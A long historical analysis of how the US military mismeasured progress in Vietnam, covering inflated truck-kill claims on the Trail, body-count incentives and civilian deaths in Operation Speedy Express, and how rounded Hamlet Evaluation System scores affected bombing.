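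A single night's report would have looked plausible. The analysts thought that 50 to 60 percent of the trucks, or about 1,700 to 2,000, were on the road each night, so 94 hits would be roughly one truck in twenty. The problem becomes obvious only when the nightly counts are added up and compared with the supply of new trucks. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, and it needed some of those at home.

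Repairs could explain part of the gap. A truck damaged in November might be running again in December, and crews could correctly count it a second time. But even if the North Vietnamese repaired all of the roughly 8,000 trucks counted as damaged that season under the new rule, that would still leave about 11,000 counted as destroyed in less than seven months. That is more than three times the fleet in southern Laos and almost two years of imports at the earlier rate.

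The sensor data implied lower losses. The sensors detected about 4,500 more trucks entering Laos from North Vietnam than going back. Analysts added 1,500 for trucks that the sensors had missed or that were already in Laos, for a total of 6,000 that the North Vietnamese might have had to replace. If 6,000 is right, about 5,000 of the 11,000 "destroyed" trucks were repaired, counted twice or never destroyed.

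Some of the trucks counted as destroyed were surely repaired, because mechanics could take parts from several burned trucks to get one running. Some were probably also counted twice, since one crew could attack a truck that another had already stopped. But most attacks that season were on moving trucks, so strikes on abandoned wrecks cannot account for much of the excess.

In 1971 North Vietnam ordered as many trucks from the Soviet Union alone as it had from all its suppliers in 1970. Nalty thinks Hanoi was more likely preparing for the invasion of March 1972 than replacing heavy losses. Four-fifths of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the invasion, and North Vietnam's imports of all kinds almost tripled in 1971.

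The estimates of the fleet and of the trucks entering Laos might have been too low, because the sensors covered only known roads. A year earlier, in May 1970, Seventh Air Force's parent headquarters, Pacific Air Forces, had pointed out that crews claimed almost 10,000 trucks in the season just ended, though at most 2,100 more trucks had entered Laos than had left. Seventh Air Force replied that the sensors missed a large part of the traffic.

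That was true, but it cast doubt on the headquarters' other main figure. Seventh Air Force used the same kind of sensors to estimate how many supplies were leaving Laos for the battlefield. If thousands of trucks could enter Laos undetected, many could presumably leave undetected too. The headquarters could defend both figures only by arguing that sensors worked much better near the exits, but the terrain there was generally less mountainous, which made it easier to build new roads.

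### What crews would have found without sensors

Even a perfect count would not have shown how much the sensors contributed. In March and April 1971, crews who had received traffic warnings from Task Force Alpha reported 1,885 trucks destroyed and 398 damaged, a fifth of all claims in southern Laos for those two months. But no one knows how many of those trucks the crews would have found without the warnings.

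Suppose a gunship crew finds ten trucks on a night when it receives sensor warnings. If it would have found eight by searching the usual roads, the warnings added two trucks to its total, but if it would have found twelve, they reduced the total by two. The record links all ten trucks to the sensors in both cases.

Task Force Alpha could have withheld its warnings on randomly chosen nights and compared how many trucks crews claimed per hour of flying with and without them. The trial would not have needed an accurate count, because the same crews would have used the same generous rule on both kinds of night, and much of the exaggeration would have cancelled out. Commanders would have had to accept that some trucks might get through on the nights without warnings, which is hard to ask in a war. Comparing the 1969–70 and 1970–71 seasons could not isolate the effect of the warnings, because the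 Air Force also added gunships, introduced bigger guns and changed its counting rule between them.

Interruptions in the bombing came closer to an experiment. From October 1970, B-52s bombed four areas near the border where roads from North Vietnam entered Laos. They had to stop or move away twice, for a few days in November because their escorts were needed elsewhere and for about two weeks in January because missiles threatened them near one of the passes. Both times the North Vietnamese rushed supplies through. General Clay, then commander of Seventh Air Force, saw "a definite cause and effect relationship" between the bombing and the traffic.

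Clay was probably right that the bombing delayed trucks. But a truck that waits a week and then gets through still delivers its load, and the rush may have been partly a backlog. The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office found that, over the whole season, bombing the entry areas had not significantly reduced the supplies entering Laos. Clay's evidence was about delay, which he conceded was difficult to compare with destruction.

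### Whether fewer supplies reached the South

Seventh Air Force estimated that only 11.7 percent of the roughly 60,000 tons that entered Laos in the 1970–71 season reached South Vietnam or Cambodia. That is about 7,000 tons in seven months, or 33 tons a day, enough to fill eight trucks carrying four tons each.

To estimate the supplies delivered, analysts took the number of trucks that sensors had detected near the exits from Laos, subtracted those that crews reported destroyed between there and the border, and added a small allowance for the rivers. Exaggerated claims of destroyed trucks could therefore lower the estimate, so the apparent agreement between the two figures was not independent evidence for either.

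There were signs that 11.7 percent was too low. By February 1971, the sensors on the road used to measure truck traffic into Cambodia had detected eleven vehicles in total. The American command thought the enemy was probably sending much of his cargo down a nearby river instead. About 5,000 more tons had entered the area around Chavane, some 25 miles from the South Vietnamese border, than had left it. Bombs may have destroyed part of that, and troops may have used some. If all of it was in storage, the share of cargo that had got through or soon could was closer to 20 percent.

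General Momyer, Seventh Air Force's former commander, later estimated that about a quarter of the supplies got through. He did not rely on the truck count, noting that the claims had at times been double the enemy's entire inventory. He believed that the bombing had limited the fighting by limiting the number of troops the North could supply. As evidence, he pointed out that North Vietnam had launched no major assault in the spring of 1971, when American troops were leaving and the South was most vulnerable. The Joint Chiefs also arrived at about a quarter, after including supplies stockpiled in southern Laos, but they concluded that this was enough for the enemy to keep up a drawn-out war almost indefinitely.

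Other insiders thought that far more had got through. Thomas Thayer, who had led a team analysing the war for the Pentagon, estimated that more than two-thirds of the cargo that started down the Trail reached the battlefield. General Keegan, looking back on his time as intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, thought that air power could impede "maybe 10 to 15 percent" of the enemy's logistics. Keegan served before the best gunships arrived, so his figure is not directly comparable with Momyer's. But better aircraft alone seem unlikely to explain why estimates of the share delivered ranged from 12 percent to well over 80 percent.

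The range matters because Hanoi could make up for losses by sending more. Thayer estimated that only about one-twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the Trail. Suppose Hanoi wanted an amount equal to 5 percent of its imports to reach the South. If two-thirds of each shipment got through, it had to send 7.5 percent of its imports. At Momyer's figure of one-quarter, it had to send 20 percent, and at Seventh Air Force's 11.7 percent, it had to send 43 percent. Hanoi could easily have sent 7.5 percent, and perhaps 20 percent if it could find the trucks and drivers. Sending 43 percent would have been a severe burden, even though its allies were paying for most of the equipment.

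Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked the CIA in October 1970 how many supplies the operations in southern Laos had stopped. CIA analysts replied in *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970) that pilots' reports had wide margins of error and that the methods for converting them into tons of lost supplies rested on questionable assumptions. They put "effective" truck losses at 24 a day in the 1969–70 dry season, or about 4,300 over six months, less than half the number crews had claimed.

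For the wet season that followed, the analysts estimated truck losses at 4 a day and judged that the bombing had destroyed few supplies. This is weak evidence against bombing in the dry season, because few supplies were moving in the rain. More usefully, the CIA suggested judging the wet-season operations by other effects, such as how much harder they made it to move supplies and how many people they forced the enemy to use to maintain and defend the Trail.

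On those terms, the campaign achieved something. Rosenau (2001), in *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, came to a similar conclusion about the small American-led teams that searched the Trail for targets on foot. The teams made Hanoi defend the Trail with resources it could have used in the South, though they did not reduce its ability to move supplies.

Colonel Herman Gilster, a wartime Air Force operations analyst, made a stronger case for the bombing about five years after it ended. He argued that deliveries peaked in 1969–70 and then fell sharply over the next two dry seasons. He suggested that North Vietnam may have invaded in March 1972 because its stocks in the South would soon be too low to fight with.

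Momyer took the lack of an offensive in 1971 as proof that the bombing was working, while Gilster thought that an offensive in 1972 might be a sign of the same thing. Gilster may be right, but if both count as evidence of success, we cannot use the enemy's behaviour to judge whether the bombing worked. Reliable records of the supplies North Vietnamese units in the South held would have been a much better test.

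The two sides disagreed less than their figures suggest. Thayer accepted that the bombing "probably did impose a ceiling", but thought it was a high one because the enemy needed so little. Gilster agreed that a small quantity of supplies could be enough as long as North Vietnam decided when to fight. It could save ammunition for months and then use it in a single offensive. Nalty concludes that bombing the supply lines could not succeed unless ground combat also forced the enemy to use up supplies faster than he could replace them.

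After the 1970–71 season, a Pentagon review group recommended that the bombing continue. It concluded that the bombing had destroyed supplies and delayed deliveries since 1965, but it could not measure how much had been destroyed or how long the delays were. It also could not tell whether North Vietnam had avoided big battles because it lacked supplies or because it was building up stocks until the Americans left.

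## What happened when units were rewarded for enemy dead

The strategy of attrition depended on knowing the enemy's losses, so units counted bodies and their superiors compared the totals. Overcounting trucks mainly produced a wrong number, but an infantry unit under pressure to report enemy dead could also raise its count by killing more people, including people who were not the enemy. Most generals who answered a 1974 survey said the body counts were often inflated. During an operation in the Mekong Delta in 1968–69, one division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, and an Army inspector later concluded that the operation might have caused several thousand civilian casualties.

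### From a rice field to Saigon

Body counts usually started with the people who had done the shooting. William Taylor, a major in the 9th Infantry Division, was flying over rice paddies with Colonel Ira Hunt when the door gunner opened fire. Hunt told him that they had just killed two Viet Cong and immediately reported the deaths for the count. Taylor had seen no weapons and nobody had shot at the helicopter, so he later asked how Hunt knew they were Viet Cong. Hunt replied that they were wearing black pajamas. When Taylor said he thought farm workers wore those too, Hunt answered that around there only the Viet Cong did. Taylor told this story almost forty years later, and Turse (2008) includes it in *A My Lai a Month* with similar accounts from other officers and soldiers of the division.

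The reports that reached Saigon contained little of this kind of detail. On the night of 26 February 1969, a team of Navy commandos led by Bob Kerrey, later a US senator, entered the village of Thanh Phong. The American command reported that the team had come under fire, killed 21 of the enemy and captured two weapons, with no American casualties. In fact, more than twenty civilians lay dead in the middle of the hamlet. Kerrey later said that they had died in crossfire, while villagers and the most experienced member of his team described a massacre. Either way, the command added the dead civilians to its total of enemy killed. The only clue available to an officer in Saigon was that a force of at least 21 had hurt nobody and left just two weapons behind.

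Honest units also made mistakes. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a study of how the Army measured its progress, lists possible kills, double counting, estimates, exaggeration and difficult terrain among the reasons the figures were unreliable. If an infantry company and a helicopter crew fire at the same ten men and each honestly reports ten dead, the headquarters that adds up the reports will double count and record twenty.

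Some superiors also ordered recounts only when the number was too low. Junior officers in the Army's 1970 *Study on Military Professionalism*, quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, said they had received quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough bodies. Such recounts may find bodies that a patrol missed, but they don't remove duplicates from counts that were already high enough.

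### What a high count was worth

Douglas Kinnard, a general who served two tours in Vietnam, told a story about a colonel who, while discussing the body count with a general, said the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. According to *Douglas Kinnard Army brigadier general and professor dies at 91* (2013), the general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't," apparently meaning that the colonel could be replaced.

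Commanders also compared kill ratios, the number of enemy dead for each American killed. Turse gives the usual American ratio as ten to one. The 9th Infantry Division, under General Julian Ewell, reported 76 to one in March 1969. The division announced in its magazine that its count for that month, more than 3,000 enemy dead, was the largest of any American division in the war. Colonel David Hackworth, who commanded one of Ewell's battalions, later wrote of a "drive to have the highest count in the land".

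A unit could raise its kill ratio by killing civilians and counting them as guerrillas, so rewarding high ratios could encourage such killings. A unit that kills 100 armed guerrillas and loses ten men has a ratio of ten to one. If it also kills 300 farmers and counts them as guerrillas, its ratio rises to 40 to one, because the farmers do not shoot back and the unit loses no more men. Better tactics can also raise the ratio, so a general who promotes officers for high ratios cannot tell from the ratio alone whether an officer's unit fought well or killed civilians.

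In 1970 the Army's acting general counsel asked a respected Vietnam veteran to review allegations against the division. The reviewer wrote that service in Vietnam could make or destroy an officer's career. If commanders also tied rest periods, leave and medals to body counts, he thought, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would be "practically irresistible". He was describing what such rewards would do, not reporting an inspection of the division's records. Soldiers' accounts support the first part of his argument. Gary Nordstrom, a medic in the division, recalled that the demand for bodies came down from the top and reached every enlisted man.

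Not every commander cared about the body count. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer quoted by HistoryNet that he did not know his division's count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". He later became the Army's chief of staff, so a low opinion of the body count did not bar a general from promotion. A captain whose colonel wanted high counts had much less freedom to ignore them.

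### Operation Speedy Express

The 9th Infantry Division's record figures came from Operation Speedy Express, which ran from December 1968 to the end of May 1969 in the Mekong Delta. Nearly six million people lived in the Delta, and State Department officials had worried that a large American force there would inevitably kill many civilians. The operation aimed to bring the population under Saigon's control. Much of it took place in Kien Hoa province, where the Viet Cong ran schools and hospitals as well as an army.

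According to *Pacification's Deadly Price*, a Newsweek investigation (Buckley, 1972), the division had 8,000 infantrymen, 50 artillery pieces and 50 helicopters, and fighter-bombers flew 3,381 strikes in support. The infantry rarely found the enemy, so the division relied heavily on firepower. Turse puts American deaths at 267, so there were 41 reported enemy dead for each American killed. There were almost 15 reported enemy dead for each captured weapon.

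In May 1970 a soldier who signed himself "Concerned Sergeant" wrote to Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, about how the division had reached such numbers. He said that his unit shot anyone who ran. Helicopters would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran, and then the crew killed him. The crew treated running as a sign of guilt, even though their helicopter had caused it. A man from Kien Hoa who did not know of the letter told Newsweek's reporters much the same thing. He said that people working in their fields became afraid and ran when helicopters came near.

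The sergeant also described how officers bypassed a safeguard. Artillery observers had maps marking populated areas, where they were not supposed to fire. When an observer refused to shell a village, the battalion commander would swear at the company commander over the radio and declare that the unit was in contact with the enemy, which allowed the guns to fire. The sergeant wrote that he was there on one such occasion and there was no contact.

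The sergeant's letter is better evidence of how soldiers chose whom to shoot than of how many people they killed, because his estimate of the deaths was rough. He thought the four battalions in his brigade killed 40 to 50 people a day. But the whole division, with ten infantry battalions, reported an average of 60 a day during Speedy Express, so his brigade would have had to account for at least two-thirds of them. He then assumed that only a tenth of his brigade's victims were murdered civilians, or 120 to 150 a month, and compared this to a My Lai every month. Turse puts the number of dead at My Lai, where American troops massacred civilians in March 1968, at more than 500, several times the sergeant's monthly figure.

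Other Americans described similar practices by aircrews. John Paul Vann, who ran the pacification effort in the Delta from February 1969, flew on some of the division's night missions. His deputy recalled that Vann found crews using early night-vision devices to fire at any people, houses or water buffalo they could see, without trying to work out who the people were. The devices helped crews detect people in the dark but not identify them. Louis Janowski, an adviser who flew on another helicopter programme in the Delta, wrote in 1970 that if 8 percent of the people in an area were Viet Cong, about 8 percent of those the helicopters killed were too, which is the share that choosing targets at random would be expected to produce.

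### Counting weapons as well as bodies

The number of captured weapons is a useful check on the body count because it is harder to invent. A soldier can report a body he never saw, or call a dead farmer a guerrilla, but he has to hand in a captured weapon. The sergeant said this was why his unit did not make up captured weapons. Instead, it reported that bullets had destroyed the missing weapons or that they had fallen into a canal or a flooded paddy.

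That excuse could sometimes be true. The American command told Newsweek in December 1971 that many of the deaths occurred at night and that helicopter units caused a high percentage of them. A helicopter crew that kills an armed man in a swamp at night is unlikely to land and look for his rifle. The command argued that searching ground full of booby traps could have killed more Americans than recovering the weapons would justify. It added that many guerrillas did not carry firearms, and a division officer said that others died before they could reach theirs.

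Some of these explanations are weaker than others. The sergeant pointed out that many canals and paddies were dry before the monsoon, and Speedy Express took place largely in the dry season. Buckley found overwhelming evidence that nearly all the Viet Cong's fighters had weapons. Viet Cong porters, medics and officials might have gone unarmed, but if the division killed many of them, its body count was a poor measure of how many fighters the enemy had lost.

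Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the share of weapons that the division recovered. If all 748 came from people it had killed, the possibilities include these:

| Weapons recovered from armed dead | Armed dead | Rest of the 10,899 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 3 | 2,244 | 8,655 |
| 1 in 8 | 5,984 | 4,915 |
| 1 in 14.6 | 10,899 | 0 |

The last column could include civilians, unarmed members of the Viet Cong, people counted twice and people who never existed. The number of weapons recovered is not enough to distinguish these groups. Even if about 5,000 of the reported dead were unarmed civilians, as one American official estimated, the division recovered only about one weapon for every eight of the others. So if the critics' figure is right, either many weapons were lost or the total included many invented or duplicate deaths.

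Comparing battalions removes some of the uncertainty. Major Edwin Deagle, second in command of one of the division's ten infantry battalions, analysed the division's statistics and found that his battalion had captured 40 percent of the weapons, six times the average for the other nine. Water and darkness hid weapons from every battalion in the Delta, so they can hardly explain a gap that large. Deagle's battalion may have met better-armed units or found more hidden stores, and he had an obvious interest in its reputation. Even so, headquarters could have started checking its body counts by asking why the other nine battalions recovered so few weapons.

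### How many of the dead were civilians

Hospital records provided evidence independent of the division's reports. The civilian hospital in Ben Tre, the capital of Kien Hoa, treated 1,882 civilians for war wounds during Speedy Express. The Viet Cong had wounded 451 of them, and "friendly" fire had wounded the other 1,431, or 76 percent. Buckley takes "friendly" to mean American, though the category may have included some South Vietnamese fire.

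In March, when the division claimed its record body count, the hospital treated 343 civilians for wounds from friendly fire, compared with an average of 218 a month in the other five months. The increase could mean that many of the dead counted as enemy were civilians, but more fighting could also explain it. The hospital treated 25 civilians for wounds from Viet Cong fire that month, compared with an average of 85, which Ewell's defenders could fairly read as a sign that the Viet Cong were attacking less.

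The records don't show how many people died, because they cover only wounded people who reached one hospital. One American official with long experience in the Delta told Buckley that at least 5,000 of the 10,899 were noncombatants. The Viet Cong's political organisation, the National Liberation Front, said in December 1969 that the division had killed 3,000 people, mostly old people, women and children, between 1 December and 1 April. The six-month total at that rate would have been 4,500. The Front had strong reason to exaggerate, yet its figure was no higher than the American official's.

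The Army's inspector general investigated the operation in 1972. HistoryNet's *Praising 'Unparalled' Pioneers of Tactical Innovation* quotes the conclusion that a "fairly solid case" could be made that civilian casualties "may have amounted to several thousand". This estimate is usually given as 5,000 to 7,000. "Casualties" normally includes the wounded, so we cannot simply subtract that range from the division's count of dead. The American command had told Newsweek that it could not substantiate the claim that a considerable proportion of the casualties were noncombatants.

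The division's total very likely included a large number of civilians, though no one can now establish exactly how many. The inspector, the hospital records and several of the division's own officers all support this conclusion, and the inspector had no obvious motive to make the Army look worse.

### Ewell and Hunt's defence

Ewell and Hunt (1974) answer their critics in *Sharpening the Combat Edge*, which the Army published in a series on the lessons of the war. They deny that they were "obsessed with body count" and argue that their methods ended up "unbrutalizing" the war. They attribute the division's results to combining military judgement with data and simple problem-solving, which seemed to bring sizeable gains in performance and efficiency. They also admit that in many cases they could not tell exactly which factors had made operations go so well, and that they had to rely on memory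 where data had gone missing.

Part of this defence is credible. The division relied heavily on night operations and snipers, and it worked on practical problems such as booby traps and the foot disease soldiers developed in flooded fields. HistoryNet's reviewer thought Hunt's 2010 book offered compelling evidence for systematic analysis in war. Units that move at night and keep more of their men healthy may well kill more of the enemy for each soldier they lose.

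A count of enemy dead cannot show whether a tactic improved. If analysts compare two helicopter tactics and choose the one with more reported kills, the higher count may come from better pilots or less careful ones. To tell which, they would need to know who was killed, but the reports often relied on what a crew had seen from the air. Truthdig's *Mortal Sins of Omission*, a critical review of Hunt's 2010 book, complains that the book mentions the body count only a handful of times.

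Hunt told Turse and another reporter in 2006 that the division did not fire artillery near villages. He found it unbelievable that soldiers would shoot innocent people just to increase a body count. Robert Gard, who commanded the division's artillery, said that no one had told him of restrictions on firing in or near villages, and that he had once argued with Ewell over whether to shell one. Ewell wrote in his report at the end of his command that the division had stressed selective firepower, but that where units did not or could not do this, the countryside "looked like the Verdun battlefields", the site of one of the most destructive battles of the First World War.

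Hackworth blamed "the Ewell-Hunt drive" for the slaughter of many innocent civilians, but he is not a fully independent witness. From January 1969 he commanded the battalion in which the Concerned Sergeant served, so he had some reason to blame his superiors. Gard and Deagle are more persuasive because both said they had objected to Ewell at the time.

### What the generals said afterwards

Kinnard ran operations analysis at Westmoreland's headquarters in 1966–67 and later served in the corps that Ewell commanded after leaving the division. He left the Army in 1970 and became a political scientist. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised not to name them. Jones, a fellow of the Army War College, reports that 64 percent replied, or about 111 generals.

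Of those who replied, 61 percent said body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio a "misleading device to estimate progress". One general wrote that the scale of the false reporting was "a blot on the honor of the Army".

The 62 or so generals who did not reply might have thought differently. The share of the whole group calling the counts inflated would be 39 percent if all of them believed the counts were sound, and 75 percent if they all agreed with the majority. Even the lower figure is high for men whose own units had produced the counts. But the answer concerns how often counts were too high, not by how much. Kinnard did not keep to this distinction when he later told The Washington Post that 61 percent had called the count "grossly exaggerated".

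### False reports, changed behaviour and the wrong measure

A body count can mislead in several ways, and fixing one may not fix another. Suppose a battalion kills 50 armed guerrillas in a month. Its commander might invent 30 more deaths and report 80, which is false reporting. His men might start shooting anyone who runs and kill 30 farmers as well, which is changed behaviour. Or he might correctly report 50 deaths in a district where the Viet Cong recruited 60 people that month, so the count is accurate but measures the wrong thing.

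An inspector who counted corpses on the battlefield would expose the 30 invented deaths, but he would still count the 30 farmers. Stricter counting could even make matters worse, because a commander who can no longer invent deaths may push his men to kill more people. His superiors would have to find out who the dead were, or stop rewarding him for the total, to prevent the killing of farmers. They would need a different measure to learn whether the Viet Cong were growing weaker in the district.

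Speedy Express involved both changed behaviour and false reporting, because soldiers killed civilians and then reported them as the enemy. Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, is a better example of a count that would have misled even if it had been accurate. American units fought a Viet Cong division in Tay Ninh province, near the Cambodian border, and reported inflicting 1,016 casualties. Aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of bombs and other weapons, about twelve tons for each casualty claimed. General William DePuy, who directed most of the fighting, was very satisfied and thought he had crippled the division. But after the first week of November the Viet Cong had refused to fight and withdrawn towards Cambodia, and they came back when the Americans left. Daddis writes that the operation did not break their political hold on the province, which few American commanders realised at the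 time.

The body count had some value in some settings. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that it was vital information in its proper context, because much of the American effort went into fighting large, well-equipped units. In the essay's view, Westmoreland's mistake was underestimating how many losses the enemy would accept and how far the enemy could control those losses. Daddis similarly thinks that counting bodies made sense against North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands, but helped little in judging whether a village in the Mekong Delta was freeing itself from the Viet Cong.

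Daddis also shows that the Army measured more than enemy dead, contrary to common belief. The American command's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports covered force ratios, enemy attacks, air missions, lost weapons, the security of bases and roads, the defence of hamlets, and control of territory and population. He argues that the command collected too much data, seldom looked for meaningful trends in it and rarely linked it to the war's objectives. He gives two main reasons. Few officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency. The command also never settled whether the main threat was the North Vietnamese army or the Viet Cong's hold on the villages, so nobody could say which figures mattered most.

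His correction fits the headquarters in Saigon better than it fits the 9th Infantry Division, where Taylor recalled that "body count was everything". The two accounts are compatible. A headquarters that collects dozens of measures without ranking them leaves each commander to choose his own, and a commander who wants to stand out will naturally pick one he can raise quickly. Ewell could report more dead within a month, but showing that a village had become loyal to Saigon might have taken years.

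General Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland in 1968, believed the right measure was the security of the population. Daddis notes that Abrams never revised the command's metrics to match this belief. When Abrams promoted Ewell in the spring of 1969, while Speedy Express was still under way, he called the division's performance "magnificent".

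## How computer scores for villages influenced bombing

Abrams already had a measure of the population's security in the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967. It graded South Vietnam's hamlets, the small settlements that made up each village. From 1970 a computer calculated the grades, and military planners used them to help choose where to bomb. Hamlets that narrowly missed a higher grade suffered more air and artillery strikes than nearly identical hamlets that narrowly earned it, and the extra strikes seem to have strengthened the Viet Cong.

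### From an adviser's judgement to a computer's rule

In the original system, the American officer who advised each South Vietnamese district chief filled in a monthly worksheet for every hamlet in the district. He graded matters such as Viet Cong attacks, local defence, schools and public works from A (secure) to E (insecure). Hamlets under Viet Cong control had a separate category.

Some advisers misgraded hamlets because the worksheet left out part of the instructions. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), a field test for the Army, describes advisers who gave hamlets an E for medical care although a good government clinic was within easy reach. The worksheet listed only visits by medical teams, and these advisers had not read the longer instructions, which allowed a higher grade for a nearby clinic.

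The economists Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, write that two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets. The United States hired a consulting firm to design something more objective. Advisers and their staff would now answer 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer would work out the grade. The firm sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels. For each submodel, the computer followed the same steps:

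1. It started by treating all five grades as equally likely.
2. For each answer, it looked up how likely that answer would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on. It then adjusted the chances using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.
3. It gave an A five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E, and worked out the hamlet's expected number of points.
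4. It rounded this score to the nearest whole number.

The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until it had a single grade.

An invented submodel has three questions. The answers for one hamlet are that the Viet Cong have not attacked this quarter, the hamlet chief sleeps at home, and the youth group has met. For each hamlet grade, the table gives the probability of each answer and the product of the three probabilities.

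| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chief sleeps at home | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Youth group met | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.432 | 0.180 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.667. Dividing each by this total gives a 65 percent chance that the hamlet is an A, 27 percent that it is a B, 6 percent that it is a C, and about 2 percent that it is a D or an E. The expected score is 4.54, which rounds to 5, an A.

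The answers for a second hamlet are the same, except that its youth group did not meet. The probability of that answer is 0.4 for an A or B hamlet and 0.5 for the rest, so the score falls to 4.46, which rounds to 4, a B.

Now suppose both hamlets score 4.6 on another submodel, which rounds to 5. To combine two submodels, the computer averaged the rounded scores and rounded down. The first hamlet has 5 and 5, so it stays an A. The second has 4 and 5, which average 4.5, so it becomes a B. If the computer had averaged the unrounded scores and rounded to the nearest whole number only at the end, the hamlets would have scored 4.57 and 4.53, and both would have been As.

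The tables for combining three submodels, reproduced in Dell and Querubin's appendix, gave the third less weight than the other two. For example, scores of A, A and E, in that order, combined to a B, while E, E and A combined to an E.

The probabilities came from military officers' opinions. The designers sent officers a survey that began, "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest. The same question could have different probabilities in two submodels. The answers about a hamlet may have been more objective than before, but the computer still scored them using the officers' guesses.

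### How planners used the grades

Most people who saw the results saw only letter grades. Dell and Querubin explain in a summary of their work that, because of technical limits, the computer never saved or printed the unrounded scores, so Air Force planners worked from the rounded grade. Officials circulated national and provincial trends on military, political and economic matters, but for individual hamlets they reported only the overall grade.

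Corps commanders, who each ran the war in one of four regions, planned more than half of the air strikes in South Vietnam in advance rather than in response to fresh intelligence. They had a fixed quota of these strikes. Until 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning an aircraft. The military cut this procedure back as the air war grew, because it would have taken too long for so many flights. A ready-made grade for every hamlet was convenient in this system, though planners also considered enemy movements, the position of friendly troops and the region's military goals.

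### Comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold

Commanders bombed places where they thought the Viet Cong were strong, so a bombed hamlet might have had more guerrillas than others even if no bomb had fallen. Comparing bombed hamlets with others therefore would not isolate the effects of bombing. The rounding gave Dell and Querubin a natural experiment, in which an arbitrary rule treats similar places differently. They found the table of probabilities among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington and the advisers' answers on computer tapes in the National Archives, and used them to recalculate the scores that the computer had never printed.

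They then compared hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above it. Their main sample has about 12,200 hamlets in 2,261 villages, and each hamlet appears once, in the first quarter in which it came close to a threshold. A hamlet just below had strikes near its inhabited areas in 5.4 percentage points more of the next quarter's months than one just above. The average was 28 percent of months, so the grade was a modest influence on bombing overall, though a clear one. The size of the gap depended on the threshold:

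| Threshold | Monthly chance of a strike, just above | Just below |
|---|---:|---:|
| A to B | 5% | 10% |
| B to C | 25% | 30% |
| C to D | about 50% | about 50% |
| D to E | 55% | nearly 75% |

The result in the last row is the most dramatic but also the least certain, because only 3 percent of the hamlets were near that threshold. Dell and Querubin suggest that planners gave hamlets with higher grades the benefit of the doubt.

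The best evidence that the grades caused the difference comes from 1969, when the computer calculated scores as a trial but nobody sent them to planners. Hamlets just below a threshold had no more strikes afterwards than hamlets just above it. Viet Cong attacks from 1964 to 1969 were also similar just above and just below the thresholds. Advisers could hardly have steered a hamlet over a threshold, because the probabilities used to calculate the scores were secret and advisers never saw the unrounded score.

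### What the extra bombing did

Dell and Querubin estimated what happened to hamlets from the first quarter after grading until the Americans withdrew. The table compares a hamlet that had no strikes with one that had strikes in 26 percent of months, which was the average.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
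| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

The increase in guerrilla squads is especially informative because their members were local. If only the Viet Cong's mobile units had increased, they might have moved in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin also looked for effects on neighbouring hamlets and found few, which usually went in the same direction as those in the bombed hamlet.

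Some American strategists had hoped that bombing would drive villagers into the cities, where the government could control them more easily. The estimates show no significant effect on hamlet populations. Bombing may have made people join the Viet Cong out of anger, or because it left them with less to lose economically. Dell and Querubin lean towards anger as the explanation, since the economic effects appeared later and were weaker, but their economic data were too rough to settle the question.

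These effects are less precise than the table suggests, and their direction is much better established than their size. Over the whole period, being just below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes by only 4.4 points, and the estimates imply that it raised the chance of a guerrilla squad by about 4.5 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives roughly one extra point of guerrilla presence for each extra point of bombing, and multiplying by the average of 26 gives the 27 in the table. This scales up a small observed difference about sixfold, assuming the effect grows in proportion. It also scales up the margin of error, so the 95 percent range for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 points to 49.

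The study depends on three main assumptions. Hamlets on either side of a threshold must have been alike before the grades arrived. They mostly were, though hamlets just below were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have a guerrilla squad in the previous quarter, a gap that could easily be chance. The grade must also have influenced bombing, which the comparison with 1969 supports. Finally, the grade must have affected hamlets only through strikes. If a low grade had also brought in soldiers or kept out aid workers, Dell and Querubin would have wrongly attributed the effects of those changes to bombing. They found no immediate change in ground operations, naval attacks, local militias or development teams.

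The data also have weaknesses. The main measure of strikes combines aircraft and artillery, and advisers recorded it on the same questionnaire as most of the outcomes. An adviser might have reported fewer guerrillas to show that bombing worked, or more to justify further bombing. Dell and Querubin therefore checked the result against separate sources. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a threshold reported more Viet Cong terrorism and thought less of the police. American ground troops also operated more often near heavily bombed hamlets as the war went on, as would be expected if security there had worsened. Both findings are consistent with the main result, although the survey covers far fewer hamlets.

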